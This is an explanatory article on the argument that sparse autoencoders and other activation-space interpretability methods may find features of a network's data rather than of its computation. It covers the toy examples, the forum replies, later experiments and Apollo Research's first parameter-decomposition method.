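# "Activation space interpretability may be doomed": the case for decomposing a network's parameters

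## Sparse autoencoders and the claim made against them in January 2025

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers look for pieces of the network that each do one recognisable job, then work out how the pieces fit together. But a network has no obvious pieces. By early 2025 the most popular way to find some was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks the numbers inside one layer into a long list of simpler patterns, many of which people can recognise as concepts.

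In January 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* on the forum LessWrong. They argued that tools of this kind probably find the wrong pieces. They worried that the patterns these tools find describe the data passing through a network better than they describe what the network does with it. Bushnaq and several colleagues were already working on an alternative that takes apart the network's weights.

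### Activations, parameters and neurons

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The numbers in the grids are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every input. The lists that pass between layers are the activations, which change with the input. When someone types a question into a language model, the model uses its parameters to compute activations, which are the intermediate results of that one calculation.

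Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP layers process each token separately. Both read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

The obvious way to start interpreting a network is to look at single neurons, each of which is one entry in a layer's list of activations. This works for some neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, which detect curves. But neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic.

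In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect individual entries of a vector to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent the words of its input. If we multiplied all of them by a random invertible matrix and applied the inverse to the weights that come next, every entry would change but the network would behave identically. The entries of the residual stream are arbitrary in the same way.

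### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues explained the jumble with the superposition hypothesis. It builds on an older idea, that networks represent features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout) as directions in the space of activations. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings again: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly the vector for "queen". If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$

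A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons. When one feature is active, however, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, with each one absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together and a function like the ReLU can filter out the small errors.

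Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They also found that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, so calculations as well as stored information can overlap. They called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

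They also acknowledged that nobody had a good definition of a feature. After considering three candidates, they loosely defined a feature as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The lack of a firm definition matters because much of the 2025 dispute is about which kind of feature methods should find.

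### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, researchers need to recover the overlapping directions. They try to do this with an SAE, a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. They run the model on a large body of text, collect the activation vectors $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

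Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The decoder then adds up the features' directions, weighted by those strengths:

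$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are constant offsets that the SAE also learns. Training minimises this loss, averaged over the data:

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

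The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Details vary between research groups, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still sets out the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

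The loss uses $\mathbf{x}$ only as the vector to reconstruct. It has no term for the later layers or the weights they apply to $\mathbf{x}$. Given a file of activations, training would produce the same SAE even if the rest of the network were deleted.

The data can be insufficient even for the SAE's own purpose. If two features always occur together, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about SAEs.

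### From directions to concepts

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

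Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a label for what it stands for. One feature in the largest SAE responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others responded to neuroscience, tourist attractions or transport infrastructure. To test whether the concept is present when the feature is active, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score from 0 to 3 how well the activating text fitted the label. They also changed the feature's strength artificially to test whether the model's output shifted to match the label, which would show that the feature affects behaviour.

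Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Some tracked deception, power-seeking or security holes in code, and manipulating them changed what the model wrote. Results like these led people to treat the features' directions as the concepts the model works with.

Templeton and colleagues did not go that far. They had no gold standard for judging a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a proxy. They also said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their features "faithfully capture model computations". Eight months later, Chughtai and Bushnaq focused their criticism on this gap.

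### Methods that look past a single layer

Researchers at Apollo had raised this worry before. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) starts from the possibility that an SAE learns more about the structure of the dataset than about that of the network's computation. Its remedy is to put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network, run the remaining layers, and train the SAE to keep the final output close to the original, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. These end-to-end SAEs explained more of the network's performance than ordinary ones, with fewer features in total and fewer active at a time.

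A transcoder changes the target in a different way. It is a wide, sparse replacement for an MLP layer: it reads the layer's input and has to predict the layer's output. Its loss, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) sets it out, again adds a sparsity penalty to an error:

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

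Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the transcoder's prediction of the layer's output, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. With a transcoder, researchers can trace a calculation through the layer feature by feature, instead of through many neurons that each apply their own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs. Crosscoders, a related design, reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of features.

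### The claim

SAEs had several known problems by January 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) lists large reconstruction errors, the lack of a canonical set of features, doubts about whether more sparsity always means more interpretability, and the lack of an explanation for why features lie where they do relative to each other. Better engineering might fix some of these. The LessWrong post makes a more fundamental objection, which would apply even to an SAE with no reconstruction error.

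Chughtai and Bushnaq use "activation space interpretability" to mean work that tries to understand a network by explaining the inputs and outputs of its layers in isolation. They claim that such work is likely to find "features of the activations, not features of the model", and that this is a problem.

Features of the activations are directions that describe the statistics of one layer's activations. As a working definition, the post proposes the decomposition that describes each layer's activations in the fewest bits. For example, a good dictionary would shorten a record of the activation vectors for a million inputs, because each vector could be specified with only a few dictionary entries. The SAE loss is a rough version of this goal, with sparsity as a proxy for a short description.

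Features of the model are the variables that the network's own later computations use. Under the working definition here, the right decomposition is the one that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network, with a node for every feature and an edge from each feature to any later feature it helps compute. The graph should have few edges, and circuits that do different things should appear as separate modules.

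Anyone with a file of activations could apply the first definition without seeing the network. Applying the second requires knowing what the network does next. The two definitions may give the same answer for some networks, but Chughtai and Bushnaq expect them to differ, because activations contain structure that the network never uses and the computation has structure that doesn't show up in any single layer. They argue for this with four constructed examples.

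The scrambled word embeddings illustrate the gap, although the post doesn't use them. Both versions of that network compute the same thing by the same steps, so they should have the same features of the model, apart from the change of coordinates. But if the scrambling stretches some directions and squashes others, the reconstruction error counts mistakes along the stretched directions more heavily, so an SAE can learn a different dictionary for each version.

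This matters because the usual plan was to find SAE features first and then study how they combine into circuits. Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that if the features are wrong, the circuits may come out as a mess of interactions that hides the network's real structure. They think less ambitious uses could suffer too. For example, someone who monitors a model by watching one of its features could be misled if that feature has no clean causal link to how the model works.

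### What the claim covers

Despite its broad title, "Activation space interpretability may be doomed" targets only methods that decompose one layer's activations without regard to anything else: SAEs, the inspection of single neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Transcoders and end-to-end SAEs also work on activations, but Chughtai and Bushnaq exempt them because training them draws on more of the network. They also exempt versions of PCA that combine activations with gradients, which measure how much a later quantity would change if an activation changed slightly.

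Chughtai and Bushnaq exempt these methods, which they think point in the right direction, but they doubt that the plain version of any public technique handles all four of their examples.

The post also hedges its main claim. The title says "may be doomed", and the summary says only that there may be a fundamental problem. Copies of the post circulate without a byline, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Chughtai and Bushnaq, who both co-wrote that review, and dates it to January 2025.

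### Three ways out

If the decompositions go wrong because they lack information about the network, the natural response is to supply more. The post suggests three ways to do this.

One possible solution is to guess in advance what form the network's computations take and build that form into the method. A correct guess would solve a lot, but Chughtai and Bushnaq call this "a bit of a chicken-and-egg situation", because good guesses require an understanding of how networks organise their features, and the favoured plan for getting that understanding was to decompose activations well and study the results.

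Another approach is to use activations or gradients from more layers. For example, one could decompose several layers together and penalise connections between features in different layers, so that training pushes towards a simple causal graph. End-to-end SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders roughly fit this approach.

The last is to use the weights, either alongside activations or instead of them. Most researchers had avoided weights because there are so many of them. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others produces 1,000 activations but contains a million weights, and the search for meaningful directions gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Chughtai and Bushnaq grant this, but argue that the weights contain the network's entire functional structure, "because they are the model". In principle, then, one could split the weights directly into circuits by looking for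 the split that minimises some measure of complexity, without decomposing the activations. Apollo was already trying this, and Braun and colleagues published a first method, for toy networks, the same month.

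## The post's four examples and the replies to them

Chughtai and Bushnaq base their case against SAEs mainly on four small examples they made up. We know how each imaginary network computes its output, so we can ask whether an SAE trained on one of its layers would find the right pieces. They argue that it probably wouldn't. Readers on LessWrong objected to all four examples, and some of their objections narrow the claim quite a lot.

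### A curve that the network ignores

Suppose a network takes in two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes a function of them. In the training data every pair happens to fall on a complicated curve, but the network hasn't learned this and treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations will trace out a curve anyway, because the network computes them from inputs that lie on one. A researcher who studies the activations could find the curve and wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

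Real training data contains many such relationships. A network of finite size can use only some of them, but the rest still affect its activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully explaining a network's activations could be much harder than explaining what the network does.

Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the parameter-decomposition paper by Braun and colleagues, suggested in a comment under the post that we test each feature by changing it. If strengthening or removing a feature doesn't change the output as expected, the feature probably reflects the data rather than the model. Templeton and colleagues had already run tests of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet.

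Mendel warned that the best vector for detecting a feature may not be the best one for changing it. He came to doubt his derivation after another commenter, Nina Panickssery, questioned it. Still, a small example shows the effect. Suppose an activation vector is $a\,(1,0) + b\,(1,1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. Its dot product with $(1,-1)$ is $a$, so $(1,-1)$ is a perfect detector for the first feature. But adding $(1,-1)$ raises $a$ by 2 and lowers $b$ by 1. To change $a$ alone, we have to add $(1,0)$.

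Interventions have other limits. Someone replying in the thread asked how anyone would know what the network *should* do once a feature is removed, and how to tell a feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to it. An intervention can also only test a candidate feature that someone has already found. Mendel accepted that a method for finding the right features directly would be more valuable, but he thought reliable tests could guide the search for such a method.

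Another commenter pointed out that transcoders and crosscoders have the same problem. Suppose an MLP layer only rotates the plane in which the curve lies. The rotation is the same for every point, so no part of it corresponds to a particular segment of the curve. A transcoder still has to predict the rotated points with few active features, and it can do this by using a separate feature for each segment. One of the post's authors agreed.

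End-to-end SAEs look better here because they are trained to preserve the network's output. One commenter thought they largely solve the problem. That seems plausible for a curve that never affects the output, but end-to-end training doesn't settle how to divide up structure that does affect it.

### A curve cut in the wrong places

The next example is a curve that the network does use. It is one-dimensional and sits in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 dictionary entries can approximate it well by cutting it into tiny segments, so that only a few entries are active at any point.

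Suppose, however, that the network's later layers use 100 directions, which cover most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE's do but a few crucial stretches much more finely. Some of these directions might match entries in the SAE's dictionary, but most wouldn't. You can't tell from the activations alone which stretches are crucial, because that depends on what the later layers compute.

Chughtai and Bushnaq had trained SAEs on the activations that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They found that the SAEs split the model's positional encoding, a curve that records each token's position in the text, into a set of features that corresponded to segments of the curve.

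Researchers can sometimes reconstruct the curve from the segments. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, accepts that straight directions are not the universal building blocks of a network but argues that SAE features can still reveal more complex shapes. Finding the curve would be progress, but researchers would still have to learn how the network divides it.

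### Colour and shape

Suppose a layer represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. An SAE with four dictionary entries could learn these features, with two active for each object, or it could learn one entry for each kind of object, with only one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training with a sparsity penalty favours the second.

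We can check this with the standard SAE loss. If the directions for colour and shape are perpendicular and have length 1, describing a red square as "red" plus "square" gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. Their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so using a single "red square" direction gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ scales both penalties by the same factor, so the single direction's penalty stays smaller.

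One commenter objected that SAEs can sometimes recover groups of features that act together compositionally. The reply defending the post was that SAEs don't *always* learn combinations. If two factors, such as colour and shape, have $n$ features each, with $k$ active at a time in each factor, then a factored dictionary has $2n$ entries, of which $2k$ are active. A composed dictionary has $n^2$ entries, one for every pair, of which $k^2$ are active if each entry is active whenever both its parts are.

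| Active features per factor ($k$) | Active entries, composed ($k^2$) | Active entries, factored ($2k$) | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | composed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | factored |

This calculation doesn't include the later layers. If those layers read colour and shape separately when $k = 1$, or read the combinations when $k = 3$, the sparser dictionary would be the wrong one.

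Mendel thought this example showed a problem with sparsity more than with looking at one layer. One could notice, without consulting the later layers, that the space splits neatly into colour and shape. Bushnaq agreed that one could notice this, but asked how one would know that the split was the right description, since activations can have a compositional structure that the model doesn't use. In other words, a better criterion than sparsity might get this case right, but it would still be a guess about the later layers.

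### Ten neurons for one number

The last example is about structure that a network creates as a by-product of its own calculations. Take an MLP layer with ten neurons that has to compute $x^2$ from a single number $x$. Each neuron can only compute a ReLU of a straight line, so the layer approximates the square with a weighted sum of ten such functions:

$$x^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} v_i\, a_i, \qquad a_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i x + b_i)$$

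The activations $a_1, \ldots, a_{10}$ form a vector in ten dimensions. The network uses only the direction given by the output weights $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \ldots, v_{10})$ and ignores the nine directions perpendicular to it. An SAE or PCA trained on the activations probably won't return $\mathbf{v}$, because nothing in the activations singles it out.

A commenter tried the small case and got similar results. PCA on the activations gave two dominant directions, and the commenter could explain both for a version without the offsets $b_i$. In that version, all activation vectors for positive $x$ are multiples of one vector, and those for negative $x$ are multiples of another. PCA recovers the plane these two vectors span, which results from how ReLUs work and gives no information about squaring.

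The same commenter then found the right direction by running PCA on gradients. This works because the layer's output is $y = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}$, so for any later quantity $L$ that depends on $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{a}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Every gradient is a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$. This supports the post rather than activation-based methods, because computing the gradient requires the output weights, the information that Chughtai and Bushnaq said was missing from activations. Gradients aren't an easy fix at scale, either. A participant in Apollo's work on partitioning weights reported that a sparsity penalty on gradient-based estimates of each part's influence was brittle and painful to train.

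With only one circuit, a researcher could read $\mathbf{v}$ from the output weights without using PCA. The post therefore scales the example up to a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions in superposition and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function is spread over ten neurons, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace, the subspaces overlap, and the later layers may use only one direction in each.

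The mistake would also be hard to spot until researchers tried to trace circuits. A direction inside the subspace for some function will tend to be active when that function is, so the texts that activate it may look related and suggest a plausible label. Like squaring, any other operation that needs several neurons, including a logical test with a true-or-false answer, will tend to leave unused structure behind.

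One commenter was less worried. They argued that even if an SAE used five or ten features to reconstruct the result, those features would still be active on the inputs where the network needs $x^2$, and a transcoder could find the square further on. One of the post's authors replied that a plain transcoder would struggle, because it would have to combine many features to form the square, but conceded that it would probably manage. The commenter also admitted that such artefacts could swamp an SAE, but tentatively thought the existing evidence suggested otherwise.

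### Is a readable description enough?

Several readers thought the examples were good but didn't justify the title. The most sustained objection was that SAEs are valuable because people can understand their features, even if those features don't match the variables the network uses. If a researcher learns that a model represents red squares and red circles, it may not matter much that the model has a single variable for red. Adding up the effects of the two features should give the effect of "red". Being able to describe the model at different levels might even be an advantage.

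One author replied that the same defence works for raw neurons. A layer's neuron activations describe it with no reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is some linear combination of them. So neurons also contain "the right underlying features", divided differently. Nobody thinks this solves the problem, because working out the right combinations from the later computation is "the whole job of a decomposition". Anyone who needs information about the later layers to do that has accepted the post's main point.

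I think this retort works against the claim that a wrong division does no harm, but it doesn't show that SAEs are no better than neurons. The commenter answered that a list of readable features makes it much easier to discover which concepts a model represents than a list of neurons does, and that knowing the concepts without the exact structure would already be amazing. Learning the concepts alone is a reasonable goal, and the four examples don't rule it out. They are a bigger problem for someone who wants to trace how the model computes its answer. The commenter also doubted that SAEs deliver a complete and readable set of concepts.

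Other readers defended single layers as a starting point. One noted that a layer's activations hold all the information the model needs for its prediction in a fairly simple space, which makes them "a great place to look". This is true, but the difficulty in the examples is that the activations also hold a lot of other information.

Mendel distinguished three possibilities. The first is that a few sensible assumptions (for example, that features are sparse and linear, and that spaces should be factored where possible) are enough to decompose a layer in most cases, and only edge cases require a look at later layers. The second is that there are many incompatible ways to decompose a layer, but simple transformations connect them, so finding any one of them is progress. The third is that any decomposition of a layer by itself is actively misleading. The usual research plan relies on one of the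 first two being true, and Mendel saw no conclusive argument against it in the post. Bushnaq agreed, and said that was why the title didn't read "is doomed".

One reader objected instead to the proposed alternative, arguing that we can't tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe unless we know what it is classifying, because identical weights could be safe on one kind of data and unsafe on another. Another reader replied that weights may still encode general ways of solving problems, which aren't tied to particular data and may matter more for safety. The objection seems right about weights studied entirely alone, but it doesn't rule out the post's other suggestion of using weights alongside activations.

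### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Made-up examples can't be used to measure how often the problem occurs in real models. One way to investigate this is to train SAEs on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any interpretable features the SAEs find must come from the data or the network's architecture.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomised versions. The first was the model before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's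 embedding replaced by new random noise every time the token appeared.

They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, with 32 features active at a time, and sampled 100 features from each. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature and then judged whether marked tokens in new passages fitted the label. The scores for trained and random networks were very similar, especially in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. For two of the models, they also trained SAEs on ten times as much data, and the pattern didn't change.

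Commenters on LessWrong objected that the scoring method explains part of this. SAEs on random networks learn many features that respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers". These features are the easiest to label, because "active on this word" predicts their activity almost perfectly, so they raise the average score. Anthropic researchers had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of its features apart from the single-token ones.

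The data from Heap and colleagues support the objection. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture learned computation in trained models, but their result shows that a high average score can't establish that they do.

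The experiment confirms that SAEs readily produce labelled features from structure that didn't come from training, which is half of the post's concern. It doesn't show that most of a trained model's features are of this kind.

In a follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it. About 52% of features were stable. The share fell sharply for a GPT-2 with random weights, although the automatic labels could still score well. This suggests that SAEs do pick up something that training put into the network. But the stable features may not be the variables the network uses, because a strong regularity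 in the data could reappear just as reliably.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they let the directions move only slightly from their random start, and in a third they froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Their main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

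| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is evidence against the suggestion that we can sort features by intervening on them. SAEs whose features were frozen at random values, or barely moved from them, supported targeted edits about as well as fully trained SAEs. A successful edit shows that a direction has some influence on the output, which is true of many directions.

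Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them very common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. SAEs may therefore fail to find even the features *of the activations*, the more modest goal that the post conceded to them.

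### One network, several dictionaries

Chughtai and Bushnaq noted that what SAEs find depends heavily on the text used to train them. It shouldn't depend on that text much if SAEs found the features of the model. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the activations of the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using general web text and the other using chat data. They then tried to rebuild the "refusal direction", a direction in the model's activations that earlier work had linked to whether the model refuses a request.

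The web-text SAE couldn't rebuild this direction from a few readable features. Its closest feature was coarse and steered the model less well than the original direction did. The chat-trained SAE did better on both counts. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the SAEs' training data.

This fits the post's argument, but the choice of data could also explain it. Web text contains few requests that a chatbot would refuse, so the relevant part of the model may hardly have been active. Any method that learns from examples will miss a mechanism that the examples don't activate, even if the method also uses the weights.

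Differences between SAEs trained on the same data are harder to explain away. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting point. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. An older design, which uses the ReLU and a sparsity penalty, was more consistent across starting points than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same difference on GPT-2, although the more consistent SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

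They also found that features that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and that as a group these features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a given feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs could find the plane, but each one divided it up differently. The activations didn't determine how to divide the plane, much as Chughtai and Bushnaq had argued with their ten-dimensional curve.

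## The first parameter decompositions, on toy networks in 2025

If we can't tell from a layer's activations how to divide it, we might be able to tell from its weights. Bushnaq and his colleagues were developing a method based on the idea that a network needs only some of its parameters on any one input. Suppose a language model has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space holds this fact, even if the weights involved are spread across several layers. When an input requires the fact, changing the parameters along that vector changes the output. On other inputs, we should be able to subtract the vector from the parameters without changing the output.

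Parameter decomposition searches for vectors, called parameter components, that add up to the network's parameters. Each component should carry out one computation, which Braun and colleagues call a mechanism. They also suggest redefining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

### Features that don't fit in one dictionary

Bushnaq later gave another reason to start with the weights. In the example, a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. The model uses both animals and attributes as variables, since circuits that look up facts about elephants read the "elephant" direction, while circuits that work out whether an animal may trouble people with allergies read the "furry" direction.

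We can write the activation vector as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features. Each sum equals the whole vector, so a dictionary that used both at full strength would produce twice the vector. Halving the strengths fixes the total, but then they no longer match the values that the circuits use. In a causal graph built from this dictionary, a circuit that depends only on "elephant" would get half its input from the elephant feature and the other half from fifty attribute features.

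Some readers replied that if an elephant is only a bundle of attributes, the model has no separate concept of an elephant, and the attributes are the real features. Bushnaq answered that every circuit that stores a fact about elephants would then have fifty connections, the kind of mess that makes raw neurons hard to interpret. He proposed finding the circuits first and then checking which directions they read and write. The example shows that a model's features don't have to form a dictionary for its activations. He guessed that such cases are common but didn't measure it.

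### How APD works

Braun and colleagues called their first method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They join all of a network's weights into one vector $\theta^*$ and look for components $P_1, \ldots, P_C$ that add up to it. Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can include weights from any layer.

The components start out random. For each batch of inputs, training then goes through these steps:

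1. Run the original network and estimate how much each component matters to the output. This estimate, the attribution, comes from gradients:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta}\cdot P_c\right)^2}$$

where $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs.

2. Keep the components with the highest attributions, an average of $k$ per input, and add them up to get a much sparser set of parameters, $\kappa(x)$.

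3. Run the network again with $\kappa(x)$, and adjust the components to reduce this loss:

$$\Big\|\theta^* - \sum_{c} P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\, f(x,\kappa(x))\big) + \alpha \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term, faithfulness, makes the components add up to the original weights. The second, minimality, makes the few active components reproduce the original output, and $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The third, simplicity, is a stand-in for the rank of each component's matrices, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. The $\lambda$s are the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each direction, and an exponent $p$ of at most 1 pushes the small ones towards zero.

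Without the simplicity term, APD could use the entire network as its only component. This would be perfectly faithful and need just one component per input, but it would explain nothing. Lee Sharkey, who worked on APD, pointed this out to Daniel Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

### Fewest bits, but for the machinery

Braun and colleagues derived the last two terms from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. For each input, they count the bits needed to list the active components and how strongly each one acts:

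$$\text{bits}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha\sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits spent on each strength.

This determines when two pieces should count as one mechanism. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and each strength takes 8. Two active rank-one pieces need 36 bits separately and 26 merged. If only one is needed, the separate piece takes 18 bits, but the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore saves 10 bits when both pieces are active and adds 8 when only one is, so it reduces the total only for pieces that usually work together.

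Chughtai and Bushnaq had used the same principle to define features of the activations. APD applies it to the parts of the network that act on them.

### Five features in two dimensions

The main test was the small network from Elhage and colleagues that squeezes five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. If only the third feature is present, the network needs only the third column, because the ReLU filters out the interference from the others. The natural mechanisms are therefore five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else.

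APD recovered all five. Standard ways of factoring a matrix couldn't do this, because $W$ has rank two and they return at most two pieces. The components also give the feature directions, since each reads a single input and writes along a single direction.

The recovered columns pointed in almost the same directions as the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be a perfect match), but they were only 89% as long. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the recovered columns were 94% as long. Braun and colleagues suspected that the minimality and simplicity terms conflicted, since shrinking a component reduces the simplicity penalty.

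### More functions than neurons

The next network had to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some stop being used during training. APD learned one component for each of the 100 functions.

They then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them sometimes increased the error when it shouldn't have.

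When they split the 50 neurons between two layers, APD found components that spanned both, but more of these mixed two functions. It did even worse on a network they had hand-written to compute four trigonometric functions. The example they showed, picked from many runs, still had some weights in the wrong component.

### Why APD couldn't scale

Every component takes up as much memory as the original network. For a network with a million parameters, 1,000 components would require storing a billion numbers.

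APD was also very sensitive to its settings, especially $k$. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for values of $k$ that produced the known mechanisms, which is impossible for a network whose mechanisms are unknown. In its summary of the work, Apollo Research suspected that picking a fixed number of components had also caused the mixing.

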